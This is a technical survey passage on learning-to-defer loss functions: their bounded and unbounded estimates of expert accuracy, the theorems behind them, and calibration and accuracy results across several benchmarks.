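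Inverting the deferral sigmoid gives the estimate $\hat a=\sigma(g_\perp)/(1-\sigma(g_\perp))=\exp(g_\perp)$, which exceeds one whenever the deferral score is positive. The loss does little to prevent this. An estimate $\hat a$ raises the expected loss above its minimum by

$$(1+a)\log\frac{1+\hat a}{1+a}-a\log\frac{\hat a}{a}.$$

The softmax loss gives exactly this penalty when the class probabilities are correct. For an expert who is always right, an estimate of 1.22 again adds only 0.01.

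Unlike the softmax estimate, $\exp(g_\perp)$ does not contain the class scores, yet it still has no upper limit.

### How the 2022 loss avoids the divisor

Cao and colleagues showed that the 2022 one-vs-all loss also fits the recipe, with a different base loss. For the class labels, this base loss is the same as the ordinary one. For deferring it is

$$\phi(g,\perp)=-\log\sigma(g_\perp)+\log\big(1-\sigma(g_\perp)\big)=-g_\perp.$$

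The second term cancels the $-\log(1-\sigma(g_\perp))$ that the example's true label contributes to the loss. An image that the expert gets right therefore counts only as a positive example, which is why the sigmoid tends to $a$. This base loss is asymmetric because the formula for deferring differs from the formula for a class.

The table gives the deferral score and its sigmoid at the exact minimum of each loss:

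| Expert's accuracy | Score, ordinary one-vs-all | Sigmoid, ordinary | Score, 2022 loss | Sigmoid, 2022 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.167 | −1.39 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.375 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.474 | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.497 | 4.60 | 0.99 |

With the ordinary loss, the score is $\log a$, so a perfect expert scores 0 and no expert scores higher. With the 2022 loss, the score is the log odds of $a$, so every real number is the right score for some accuracy. The 2022 loss also penalizes overestimates more. For an expert who is right 90% of the time, an expected loss 0.01 above the minimum allows an estimate as high as 1.10 under the ordinary loss, but only 0.94 under the 2022 loss.

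### The theorem and its proof

Cao and colleagues generalized the test case to all symmetric base losses. In their theorem, an estimator is a function that converts scores into probabilities and returns exactly $\eta$ and $a$ whenever the scores minimize the expected loss. Suppose the base loss is symmetric and consistent, and at least one estimator exists for the deferral loss built from it. Then there is an estimator with no upper limit, and every bounded estimator is a modified version of it. (As printed, the theorem first describes every estimator as unbounded, which would contradict its second half. The proof shows only that an unbounded one exists.)

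The proof starts from any estimator for the deferral loss. Dividing the estimator's outputs by $1+a$ gives the $q$'s, so the estimator can also recover the probabilities of an ordinary problem with $K+1$ classes. So far this works only if deferring has probability at most 1/2, because $a$ is at most 1.

Symmetry extends the estimator to the remaining cases. For example, "benign", "malignant" and deferring could be assigned the probabilities $(0.15,\,0.05,\,0.80)$. No expert could produce these, since the expert's accuracy would have to be 4, but they are valid probabilities for an ordinary three-class problem, and some list of scores minimizes the base loss for them. If we swap the scores of "benign" and deferring, then by symmetry the new scores minimize the loss for the probabilities $(0.80,\,0.05,\,0.15)$. Deferring now has a probability below 1/2, so the estimator recovers all three numbers,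 and swapping the first and last back gives the original ones. By consistency, the deferral score is the highest if deferring is the most probable option, so we know when to make the swap.

The extended estimator can recover any value of $q_\perp$ between 0 and 1. The inversion formula $q_\perp/(1-q_\perp)$ then gives the correct accuracy for every real expert, so it is a valid estimator. But it gives 4 for the scores in the example, although an accuracy cannot exceed 1, and it grows without limit as $q_\perp$ approaches 1.

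The swap is impossible with the asymmetric base loss of the 2022 method. If deferring had a probability above 1/2, no scores would minimize that loss, because its expected value would keep falling as $g_\perp$ rose. So there are no minimizing scores that would naturally be read as an estimate above one. Cao and colleagues describe this base loss as consistent for ordinary classification, which is too strong for the same reason. The consistency of the 2022 deferral loss is unaffected, because the recipe never gives deferring a probability above 1/2.

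### Bounded estimators as patches

The second half of the theorem follows from the definition of an estimator. Any two estimators for the same loss return $\eta$ and $a$ at all scores that minimize the expected loss for some real expert. They can therefore differ only at other scores, which for the softmax loss are those with $p_\perp>1/2$.

Clipping is one such patch, but replacing every estimate above one with 0.75 would also give a valid estimator in the theorem's sense. The theory gives no reason to prefer either, because they differ only on scores that exact minimization never produces. Real training does produce such scores, as the CIFAR-10 simulation showed.

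This half of the theorem uses only the definition, so it also holds for asymmetric losses. It does not cover recalibration on held-out data. The Platt scaling in the earlier example turns a raw estimate of 0.75 into about 0.60. At a true optimum, the raw estimate is correct and this scaling would introduce an error, so the recalibrated output is not an estimator in the theorem's sense. The recalibrated output may still be more accurate for a real network, which does not reach the optimum.

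### Limits of the result

The theorem concerns the range of the estimates, and a bounded estimate can still be wrong. One could even keep the 2020 loss and make its estimates bounded by restricting the scores, which the theorem assumes are free. Let the network output a number $s$ in place of the deferral score, and set

$$g_\perp=\log\sum_k\exp(g_k)+\log\sigma(s).$$

The estimate of the expert's accuracy is then $\sigma(s)$, which is always below one, and the expected loss is still lowest at $\sigma(s)=a$. But the loss penalizes overestimates as weakly as before. For an expert who is right 90% of the time, an estimate of 0.99 adds 0.002 to the expected loss, compared with 0.14 under the 2022 loss. A network trained this way could easily be overconfident even though its estimates are always valid.

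The theorem also does not imply that a symmetric loss must do badly in a given experiment. If an expert is right only 20% of the time, the correct deferral score under the ordinary one-vs-all loss is −1.61, and the network would have to overestimate the expert's accuracy fivefold for its estimate to reach one. On the tweets labelled for hate speech, Cao and colleagues measured a calibration error of 1.8% for the ordinary loss and 1.7% for the 2022 loss.

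Within this recipe, a loss must be asymmetric to avoid the defect, but asymmetry is not sufficient. Doubling both terms for the deferral score in the ordinary one-vs-all loss makes it asymmetric, yet the minimum stays at $a/(1+a)$ and the inverted estimate is still unbounded. The defect depends on whether the network can output scores that are not right for any expert. Symmetry guarantees that such scores exist, but other designs can too.

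A fee for consulting the expert can also distort the estimate from an asymmetric loss. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, write the recipe with a fee $c$, which adds the base loss of every class, weighted by $c$, whenever the expert is wrong. With the base loss of the 2022 method, the deferral sigmoid then tends to

$$\frac{(1-c)\,a}{1+Kc\,(1-a)}.$$

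For ten classes, a fee of 0.1 and an expert who is right half the time, this equals 0.3, the same wrong value that the usual inversion gives for the softmax loss. Someone who knows the fee can solve for $a$.

Montreuil and colleagues agree that the invalid estimates come from the divisor that the classes and experts share. They object that a correct range and a consistent loss don't determine how much weight each example gets in training. Under the softmax loss for several experts, an image that six of eight experts get right has seven times the weight it would have in ordinary classification. Such images tend to be easy, so training concentrates on them and neglects those where the choice between answering and deferring is close.

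## 2023: the asymmetric softmax loss

Cao and colleagues traced the invalid estimates to the symmetry of the 2020 loss and proposed a loss that keeps the softmax for the classes but normalizes the expert's output differently. Its class probabilities sum to one, and its estimate of the expert's accuracy is a separate number between 0 and 1. In their experiments, the new loss was usually the best calibrated of four, but its lead over the 2022 one-vs-all loss was small. The results suggest that unbounded estimates are only part of the problem with the 2020 loss.

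### The function

The network outputs the same scores as before, $g_1,\dots,g_K$ for the classes and $g_\perp$ for deferring. The class probabilities come from an ordinary softmax that ignores $g_\perp$:

$$\hat\eta_k=\frac{\exp(g_k)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(g_i)}.$$

The estimate of the expert's accuracy is

$$\hat a=\frac{\exp(g_\perp)}{\exp(g_\perp)+\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(g_i)-\max_i\exp(g_i)}.$$

The denominator contains the expert's own term and the terms of all the classes except the one with the highest score. Call that class $k^*$, and write $B$ for the sum of $\exp(g_k)$ over the other classes. Then

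$$\hat\eta_{k^*}=\frac{\exp(g_{k^*})}{\exp(g_{k^*})+B},\qquad \hat a=\frac{\exp(g_\perp)}{\exp(g_\perp)+B}.$$

With at least two classes, $B$ is positive, so $\hat a$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Both expressions have the form $t/(t+B)$ with the same $B$, and this fraction grows with $t$. So the expert has a higher probability than the top class exactly when it has a higher score. The softmax already ranks the classes by their scores, so the option with the highest score always has the highest probability.

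For the lesion that is benign with probability 0.8 and malignant with probability 0.2, we can choose $\exp(g_k)$ to be 0.8 for "benign" and 0.2 for "malignant", because adding a constant to all the scores changes none of the outputs. Then $B=0.2$, and solving $\hat a=a$ gives $\exp(g_\perp)=0.2\,a/(1-a)$.

| Dermatologist's accuracy | $\exp(g_\perp)$ | $\exp(g_k)$ for "benign" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
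| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | answer |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | tie |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 | defer |

In general, when the outputs are correct, the expert's score exceeds that of the top class by

$$g_\perp-g_{k^*}=\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{\eta_{k^*}}{1-\eta_{k^*}}.$$

This is also the gap at the minimum of the one-vs-all loss, where each score is the log odds of its probability.

### Why the largest class term is left out

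If the denominator kept all the class terms, the output would be the ordinary softmax share of deferring, and training it to equal $a$ would require $\exp(g_\perp)=a/(1-a)$ in the example. For a dermatologist who is right 60% of the time, this is 1.5, which is above the 0.8 for "benign". The estimate of 0.6 would be correct, but a system that takes the highest score would defer an image that it should classify itself. It would defer that image whenever the dermatologist's accuracy was above 0.44.

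A plain sigmoid of $g_\perp$ would not work with this decision rule either. Adding 5 to both class scores leaves the class probabilities unchanged but could raise the score for "benign" above the expert's score. The asymmetric softmax avoids this because the class scores in its denominator put the expert's score on the same scale as the class scores.

Both problems disappear if the system compares the probabilities instead of the scores. Leaving out the largest term is therefore one of several solutions, and it suits a system that picks the highest score.

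Montreuil and colleagues rewrite the estimate as

$$\hat a=\sigma(g_\perp-\log B),$$

an ordinary sigmoid whose zero point depends on the classes that are not in the lead. They also note that the function is only piecewise smooth. When another class takes the lead, $B$ becomes a sum over different classes, so the slope can change abruptly, although the estimate itself does not jump.

In the earlier ten-class example, the symmetric softmax estimate of the expert's accuracy rose from 0.94 to 1.79 on an image where the network was less sure of the class. With the same scores, the asymmetric estimate falls from 0.94 to 0.84, because the runner-up class adds to $B$. The expert has not changed, so the fall is still an error, but the estimate no longer rises when the network is unsure.

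### The loss and its minimizer

The asymmetric softmax loss on a training example $(x,y,m)$ is

$$L=-\log\hat\eta_y-\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\log\hat a-\mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}\log(1-\hat a).$$

It adds the usual log loss for the label to a yes-or-no log loss for whether the expert is right. At a fixed input, the expected loss is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\log\hat\eta_k\;-\;a\log\hat a-(1-a)\log(1-\hat a).$$

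The sum over the classes is lowest at $\hat\eta=\eta$, and the rest is lowest at $\hat a=a$. The two parts share the class scores, but both can reach their minimum together because the class probabilities do not depend on $g_\perp$. Once the class scores give $\hat\eta=\eta$, raising $g_\perp$ from very low to very high takes $\hat a$ through every value between 0 and 1, including $a$. The minimizer therefore recovers all the probabilities, and since the highest score belongs to the highest probability, the loss is consistent. Cao and colleagues remark that any other strictly proper loss could replace the log loss on the classes.

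The asymmetric softmax loss, like the one-vs-all loss, counts no image twice, so the divisor $1+a$ of the 2020 loss does not appear. It also penalizes overestimates of the expert's accuracy as much as the one-vs-all loss does.

Any list of finite scores is the exact minimizer of the asymmetric softmax loss for some class probabilities and some expert. Cao and colleagues prove that this is why no unbounded estimator exists for this loss. With the one-vs-all loss, any finite deferral score is the exact minimizer for some expert, but not every list of finite class scores is the exact minimizer for some class probabilities.

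Unlike the 2020 loss and the one-vs-all loss with log losses, the new loss is not convex in the scores, because $-\log(1-\hat a)$ contains the term $-\log B$, which can curve downwards when there are three or more classes. This probably matters little in practice, since the loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights anyway.

### The regret bound

Cao and colleagues prove that if training leaves the expected loss $\varepsilon$ above its minimum, the system's error rate is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ above the best possible. The same bound holds for the error rate the classifier would have if it answered every input itself. The bound is 14 percentage points for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 1.4 for $\varepsilon=0.0001$.

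The proof starts from Pinsker's inequality, by which the excess loss at an input is at least

$$\tfrac12\Big(\sum_k|\hat\eta_k-\eta_k|\Big)^2+2(\hat a-a)^2.$$

Suppose the system's choice at this input is $\Delta$ less accurate than the best option. The output for its choice is at least as high as the output for the best option, so the errors in those two outputs add up to at least $\Delta$. If both options are labels, the sum in the formula is at least $\Delta$, and the excess loss is at least $\Delta^2/2$.

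If one option is the expert, let $d$ be the error in the label's output and $b$ the error in the expert's. The class outputs sum to one, so an error of $d$ in one of them forces errors totalling at least $d$ in the others. The excess loss is then at least $2d^2+2b^2$, which is at least $(d+b)^2$ and therefore at least $\Delta^2$. In both cases $\Delta$ is at most the square root of twice the excess loss, and averaging over the inputs preserves the bound. (The printed proof reduces the expert's term too far for one of its steps to hold, but the theorem is correct.)

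Pinsker's inequality also bounds the mean squared error of the estimate $\hat a$ by $\varepsilon/2$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most about 0.07, and the expected calibration error can't exceed the same bound. The one-vs-all loss has the same guarantee because it applies the same log loss to the expert's estimate.

Cao and colleagues point out that the guarantee for the classifier is not automatic, since the best deferring system may contain a classifier that is poor on the inputs the system defers. Their loss trains the classifier on every image, whether or not the expert is right. This can be a disadvantage for a model with limited capacity. In Mozannar and Sontag's example, which has two groups of inputs and a linear classifier, the classifier should ignore the larger group, and a loss that trains it to fit both leaves $\varepsilon$ large and the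 bound uninformative.

Another theorem in the paper bounds how far a model trained on $n$ examples can be from the best model in its family. One term in this bound is $4M\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss on an example and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. With $M=5$, 50,000 images and $\delta=0.05$, this term alone is 0.12. Even if the family contains the ideal model, the bound then guarantees only that the system error is within 49 percentage points of the best, so the case for the loss depends on experiments.

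The bound also assumes that consulting the expert is free. Liu and colleagues report that the losses proposed for learning to defer underfit the classifier when there is a fee. If the fee is added using the method of Charusaie and colleagues, the asymmetric softmax estimate tends to the same distorted value as the one-vs-all estimate.

### Calibration in the four-way comparison

Cao and colleagues compared four losses: the symmetric softmax loss of 2020, the recipe applied to the ordinary one-vs-all loss, the one-vs-all loss of 2022, and their own asymmetric softmax loss. The ordinary one-vs-all loss is a control because it has no softmax but still gives unbounded estimates.

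On CIFAR-100, they trained a 28-layer network for 200 epochs with the simulated experts described earlier. The datasets with human answers were CIFAR-10H, the tweets, ImageNet-16H at two noise levels, and chest X-rays to be checked for airspace opacity, a cloudy patch in the lung. For these, they trained only a small model on the features of an existing network. They ran every experiment five times and computed the ECE with 15 bins. They clipped the estimates of the two symmetric losses first, but did not recalibrate any of the estimates.

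The table gives the ECE of the expert's estimated accuracy, in percent:

| Data and expert | Symmetric softmax | Ordinary one-vs-all | One-vs-all (2022) | Asymmetric softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 94% on 20 classes | 4.86 | 5.15 | 4.35 | 4.63 |
| CIFAR-100, 94% on 40 classes | 9.22 | 9.38 | 6.81 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-100, 94% on 60 classes | 11.10 | 7.70 | 7.34 | 5.96 |
| CIFAR-100, 75% on 20 classes | 5.07 | 5.57 | 4.78 | 4.34 |
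| CIFAR-100, 75% on 40 classes | 12.82 | 7.14 | 5.75 | 5.58 |
| CIFAR-100, 75% on 60 classes | 18.70 | 7.47 | 6.10 | 5.58 |
| CIFAR-10H | 6.64 | 2.46 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Tweets | 3.95 | 1.77 | 1.73 | 1.53 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise level 80 | 18.31 | 12.79 | 8.69 | 7.39 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise level 95 | 22.92 | 11.68 | 11.57 | 8.13 |
| Chest X-rays | 6.69 | 6.73 | 3.98 | 3.87 |

Both bounded estimates have lower error than the symmetric softmax estimate in every row. On CIFAR-100, the gap is widest for the expert who is right 75% of the time on 60 classes. The error there is 18.70% for the symmetric softmax, 6.10% for one-vs-all and 5.58% for the asymmetric softmax. The symmetric softmax loss from 2020 does worst when the expert is useful on many classes but far from perfect, because clipping the estimate to one does the most harm there.

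The asymmetric softmax has a lower error than the 2022 one-vs-all loss in ten of the eleven rows. One-vs-all has the lower error with the 94% expert who knows 20 classes, and the two are practically equal on CIFAR-10H. Most of the other differences are also small, and only one, for the 94% expert who knows 60 classes, is more than twice its standard error. The consistent direction suggests a real advantage, but five runs per setting are too few to establish its size.

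The error on ImageNet-16H is still large, at 8.13%, perhaps because the expert's output there came from a linear model on fixed features.

### How much boundedness explains

Unbounded estimates do not fully explain the differences in error. If they did, the errors would be similar within each pair of losses and higher for the symmetric pair. This holds on the chest X-rays, where the symmetric losses have errors of 6.69% and 6.73% and the asymmetric losses 3.98% and 3.87%. On the tweets, however, the symmetric one-vs-all loss has unbounded estimates but an error of only 1.77%, close to the asymmetric losses' 1.73% and 1.53% and less than half the symmetric softmax's 3.95%. On ImageNet-16H at noise level 95, the two one-vs-all losses again differ by only 0.11 points, while the symmetric softmax has nearly twice their error.

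Averaged over the eleven rows, the calibration error is 10.9% for the symmetric softmax loss of 2020, 7.1% for the ordinary one-vs-all loss, 5.6% for the asymmetric one-vs-all loss of 2022 and 5.0% for the asymmetric softmax. Switching from the symmetric softmax to the ordinary one-vs-all loss lowers the error by 3.9 points, although both have unbounded estimates. Making the one-vs-all loss asymmetric lowers it by another 1.4 points. So in these tests, nearly three quarters of the difference in error between the 2020 and 2022 losses has a cause other than the one in Cao and colleagues' theorem.

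The class scores are a plausible cause. The symmetric softmax estimate rises when the network is unsure of the label. The asymmetric softmax estimate also depends on the class scores, but it falls as the second-highest class score rises. The ordinary one-vs-all estimate does not depend on them. This would also explain why the two symmetric losses are equal on the X-rays, which have only two labels. It does not explain why the ordinary one-vs-all loss is slightly worse than the symmetric softmax for three of the CIFAR-100 experts, and nobody seems to have tested the idea directly.

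Platt scaling on held-out data might also remove much of the difference between the four losses.

### Accuracy and coverage

Each cell below gives the system's error rate and then its coverage, the share of inputs that it answers itself, both in percent:

| Data and expert | Symmetric softmax | Ordinary one-vs-all | One-vs-all (2022) | Asymmetric softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 94% on 20 classes | 24.6 / 78 | 27.0 / 85 | 25.6 / 90 | 24.5 / 98 |
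| CIFAR-100, 94% on 40 classes | 21.9 / 58 | 27.3 / 68 | 23.2 / 80 | 22.2 / 92 |
| CIFAR-100, 94% on 60 classes | 18.7 / 40 | 18.4 / 58 | 19.6 / 70 | 19.3 / 85 |
| CIFAR-100, 75% on 20 classes | 25.5 / 86 | 26.5 / 90 | 25.9 / 93 | 24.6 / 99 |
| CIFAR-100, 75% on 40 classes | 25.1 / 75 | 26.9 / 78 | 25.7 / 83 | 24.3 / 97 |
| CIFAR-100, 75% on 60 classes | 24.1 / 60 | 25.3 / 69 | 22.8 / 80 | 22.5 / 93 |
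| CIFAR-10H | 3.8 / 41 | 4.3 / 37 | 4.0 / 93 | 3.7 / 94 |
| Tweets | 8.7 / 70 | 8.7 / 70 | 9.6 / 77 | 8.1 / 82 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise level 80 | 10.6 / 23 | 10.5 / 22 | 10.4 / 26 | 7.9 / 37 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise level 95 | 15.1 / 26 | 15.2 / 23 | 14.2 / 22 | 12.6 / 39 |
| Chest X-rays | 10.3 / 15 | 10.2 / 14 | 10.1 / 19 | 10.1 / 14 |

The asymmetric softmax system has a lower error rate than the 2022 one-vs-all system in every row, by up to 2.4 points. Despite its poor calibration, the symmetric softmax has a slightly lower error rate than both with the 94% expert who knows 40 or 60 classes. The one-vs-all result on tweets is doubtful because Cao and colleagues also report a different error rate, 8.6%, for that system when it may defer at most 30% of the tweets. It defers only 23% without the limit, so the limit should have had no effect, and the two figures probably come from different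 runs.

Cao and colleagues treat high coverage as an advantage of their loss and state that it is always significantly higher than that of the other losses. This is true except on the chest X-rays, where one-vs-all has higher coverage. But high coverage can also mean that the system ignores a useful expert. One expert correctly labels 94% of the images in 20 classes, which make up a fifth of the data. The asymmetric softmax system defers less than 2% of all images to this expert and gets about a quarter of all images wrong. If its classifier errs at that rate on the 20 classes too, deferring every image in those classes to the expert would cut the system's error by almost four percentage points.

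An overconfident classifier could produce this result. If the network gives its top class a probability of 0.99 on an image where 0.8 would be right, it will not defer even to an expert whose accuracy it correctly estimates at 0.94. Cao and colleagues measured calibration only for the estimate of expert accuracy, although the decision to defer depends just as much on the class probabilities.

### Limits on deferral

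Cao and colleagues also measured the error rate when the system may defer only 10%, 20% or 30% of the inputs. If it wants to defer more, the classifier takes over the deferred inputs with the lowest estimated expert accuracy until the limit is met. These are some of their error rates for a limit of 10%:

| Data and expert | Symmetric softmax | Ordinary one-vs-all | One-vs-all (2022) | Asymmetric softmax |
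|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 94% on 60 classes | 59.4% | 42.5% | 31.9% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 75% on 60 classes | 42.3% | 36.7% | 27.2% | 22.5% |
| CIFAR-10H | 50.3% | 52.8% | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Tweets | 25.5% | 24.2% | 16.5% | 15.1% |
| ImageNet-16H, noise level 95 | 68.6% | 68.9% | 71.1% | 57.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 77.5% | 77.3% | 72.6% | 71.7% |

They take these figures as evidence that their loss also trains a good classifier. However, some of the error rates are too high for any trained classifier. On the chest X-rays, the symmetric softmax system defers 84.5% of the images when there is no limit, so the limit moves 74.5% of all images to the classifier. The error rate rises by 67 points, so the classifier was wrong on at least 90% of the images it took over. The task has only two answers, so reversing the classifier's answers would have made at least 90% of them right. On CIFAR-10H,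 the same calculation gives an error rate of at least 95% on the images the classifier took over, while random guessing among the ten classes would give 90%.

Most likely, the evaluation kept deferral as an option after the limit was reached, so every image deferred beyond the limit counted as an error. The budgeted error would then mostly reflect the coverage. The difference between 50% and 4% on CIFAR-10H would show that the symmetric softmax system selects deferral for far more images, but would provide little evidence about its classifier.

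The order in which images go back to the classifier is not ideal either. The system should keep deferring the images where the expert's advantage over the classifier is largest, but it sorts by the expert's accuracy alone. It therefore gives back an image that the expert gets right with probability 0.80 and the classifier with 0.30 before one where the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.94.

### An independent test

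*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) compares seven deferring systems, including ones based on the symmetric softmax, one-vs-all and asymmetric softmax losses. It examines how much accuracy a system gains on the deferred cases from having the expert answer instead of the classifier. On synthetic data, where the expert is better on some inputs and the classifier on others, the asymmetric softmax system was the most accurate of the seven.

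Its gain from deferral was 9.5 percentage points when it deferred every case and 41.7 points when it deferred only the top-ranked tenth. The scores therefore ranked the cases where deferral helped most near the top. Palomba and colleagues used a single split of the data and did not measure calibration, so their result supports the loss's decisions and ranking, but not its probabilities.

### Several experts

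In an appendix, Cao and colleagues extend the loss to several experts. Each expert $j$ gets a score $g_{\perp,j}$ and the estimate

$$\hat a_j=\frac{\exp(g_{\perp,j})}{\exp(g_{\perp,j})+B},$$

with the same $B$ for all of them, and the loss adds one yes-or-no log loss per expert. At the minimum each estimate equals the expert's true accuracy $a_j$, and the experts' scores do not enter each other's estimates. They did not test this version. Because every estimate contains the class scores through $B$, each expert's errors also change the class scores during training, and Montreuil and colleagues later found that this interference grows with the number of experts.

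## 2022 to 2026: what the estimates are used for and how much calibration each use needs

A system that only compares the expert's estimated accuracy with its own top class probability can work with badly calibrated estimates. The size of the estimate starts to matter when deferral is penalized or limited, or when a person reads the estimate. Even perfect calibration does not guarantee good decisions, because calibration holds on average across inputs and the system has to decide on each input individually.

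### Deferral without a cost

When consulting the expert is free, the decision to defer depends only on whether the estimate of the expert's accuracy is above or below the largest class probability. If the expert's accuracy is 0.75 and the largest class probability is 0.70, estimates of 0.71, 1 and 3 all lead to the correct decision, which is to defer.

Clipping estimates of expert accuracy that are above one to exactly one never changes a decision of the softmax system with one expert. The estimated class probabilities are positive and sum to one, so with at least two classes the largest is below one. Both the original estimate and the clipped value exceed it, so the system defers in either case.

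With several experts, clipping can erase the order between them. Estimates of 1.4 and 1.1 both become 1, for example, so the system should choose between those two experts by their raw scores. If the set of available experts changes, the system also has to rank the others correctly for when the best one is unavailable. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers this case and defines the loss at an input as the accuracy of the best available option minus that of the chosen one.

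### Deferral costs

If each consultation costs as much as $c$ errors, the system has to subtract $c$ from the expert's accuracy before comparing it with the top class probability, and the size of the estimate matters. With an expert accuracy of 0.75, a top class probability of 0.70 and a cost of 0.10, deferring is worth 0.65, so the system should make the prediction itself. If clipping has set the estimate to one, deferring appears to be worth 0.90, and the system defers and loses 0.05 on every such input. Any estimate below 0.80 would give the right decision.

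When consulting the expert has a cost, clipping the estimate of expert accuracy to 1 can change the decision, and any change is an improvement if the class probability is accurate. For example, with a top class probability of 0.95 and a cost of 0.10, even a perfect expert is not worth consulting. The system would defer on a raw estimate of 1.2 but answer by itself if the estimate were clipped.

The cost of deferring may change after training, for example if the experts become busier. In *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) point out that the same accurate estimates work for every cost. They train without the cost, which avoids the underfitting caused by including it in training, and subtract it only when the system decides whether to defer. Their loss combines a softmax for the classes with a separate sigmoid for the expert.

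The experts in the tests were networks trained on only some of the classes, such as the dogs in ImageNet. At most deferral rates, the method was more accurate than the softmax and one-vs-all losses with a built-in penalty for deferring, and the gain was largest when the system deferred few images.

The penalty for deferring can change from one case to the next. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a language model that passes questions to experts with a waiting queue. The experts are always right, and the model's accuracy at each level of confidence is unknown. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for adding a question to the queue, the system should defer when that accuracy is below 0.8. If a longer queue raises the penalty for deferring to 0.5, the system should defer only when the accuracy is below 0.5.

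Saketos and colleagues prove that the performance lost by having to learn these accuracies grows at most in inverse proportion to the smallest nonzero gap between an accuracy and the threshold. Rough estimates are enough for accuracies far from the threshold. But a threshold that moves with the queue passes through more of the range, so more estimates have to be precise.

### Limited budgets

If the expert can take only a fixed share of the inputs, the system should defer those with the largest gain, $a(x)-\max_k\eta_k(x)$. This is equivalent to setting the deferral cost to the gain at the cut-off, so the sizes of both estimates matter again.

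Clipping accuracy estimates to one discards differences in expert accuracy that the system needs to rank images for deferral. Suppose the expert's accuracy is 0.95 on one image and 0.75 on another, and the classifier's top class probabilities are 0.60 and 0.50. The true gains from deferring are 0.35 and 0.25. If clipping sets both accuracy estimates to one, the estimated gains become 0.40 and 0.50, and the system wrongly ranks the second image above the first. Among images with clipped estimates, only the top class probability affects the order. In the 2022 CIFAR-10 simulation, 39.4% of the test images had such estimates, so a system that defers 10% or 20% of images could choose all of them without regard to the expert's accuracy.

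The raw estimates keep the ranking that clipping removes, but they also rise when the network is unsure of the label, so the ranking may be wrong. Recalibrating them on held-out data at least puts them on the same scale as the class probabilities.

Even with exact probabilities, finding the best deterministic deferral rule under a budget is NP-hard when there are finitely many distinct inputs, as Charusaie and Samadi (2024) prove in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*. The difficulty is the same as in packing a knapsack with items of different weights. Suppose three groups of identical inputs make up 30%, 40% and 20% of the data, deferring them raises accuracy within each group by 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, and at most 50% of the data can be deferred. The best deterministic rule defers the 30% and 20% groups, which adds 12 percentage points of overall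 accuracy. Deferring the 30% group and a random half of the 40% group adds 13 points, and this rule is easy to find by sorting the groups by gain.

### How errors in the estimates reduce accuracy

A short calculation bounds the accuracy that a system loses through errors in its estimates. At a given input, let $v_i$ be the true probability that option $i$ is right, where an option is either a label or the expert, and let $\hat v_i$ be its estimate. Suppose the system picks option $i$ although option $j$ is best. The loss is

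$$v_j-v_i=(v_j-\hat v_j)+(\hat v_j-\hat v_i)+(\hat v_i-v_i)\le|v_j-\hat v_j|+|v_i-\hat v_i|.$$

The middle term is at most zero because the system picked the option with the higher estimate. At most one of the two options is the expert, so averaging over the inputs gives

$$\text{lost accuracy}\le \mathbb{E}\,|\hat a-a|+\mathbb{E}\sum_k|\hat\eta_k-\eta_k|.$$

If the estimate of the expert's accuracy is off by 0.03 on average and the class estimates by a total of 0.04, the system loses at most seven percentage points of accuracy. A known deferral cost lowers the true and estimated value of the expert equally, so the same bound holds at every cost. Narasimhan and colleagues prove a looser bound, which counts the error in the expert's estimated accuracy twice.

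This bound uses the errors at individual inputs. The expected calibration error cannot replace them, because it compares averages over all inputs that receive the same estimate.

### Calibrated estimates that lead to bad decisions

Suppose an expert is right on 90% of one half of the inputs and 50% of the other half, and the classifier is right on 80% of both. The best system defers the first half and answers the second, for an accuracy of 85%. The table compares four ways of estimating the expert's accuracy:

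| Estimate on the two halves | ECE | What the system does | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 30% | defers everything | 70% |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0% | answers everything | 80% |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 29% | defers the first half | 85% |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0% | defers the first half | 85% |

The constant estimate of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, since the expert is right on 70% of all inputs, but a system that uses it never defers. The estimates of 0.99 and 0.01 lead to the best decisions even though they are badly calibrated.

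*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss from imperfect probabilities into two parts that match this example. It studies yes-or-no decisions in which acting is the better choice if a probability exceeds a threshold $t$. Deferral fits this description when the classifier's accuracy is $t$ everywhere. Let $c(p)$ be the share of inputs with estimate $p$ on which the expert is right. The loss from miscalibration is $|c(p)-t|$ if $p$ and $c(p)$ lie on opposite sides of $t$, and zero otherwise. With a constant estimate of 1, this loss is $|0.7-0.8|$, or 10 points.

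The remaining five points come from what they call grouping loss, the variance $V$ of the true probabilities among inputs with the same estimate. No recalibration of the estimate alone can recover them. They prove that this part of the loss is at most

$$\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{V+(c(p)-t)^2}-|c(p)-t|\Big).$$

In the example, $V=0.04$, so the bound is 6.2 points, close to the actual 5. The bound is largest when $c(p)$ equals the threshold, so grouping loss can do the most harm where the expert and the classifier appear equally good.

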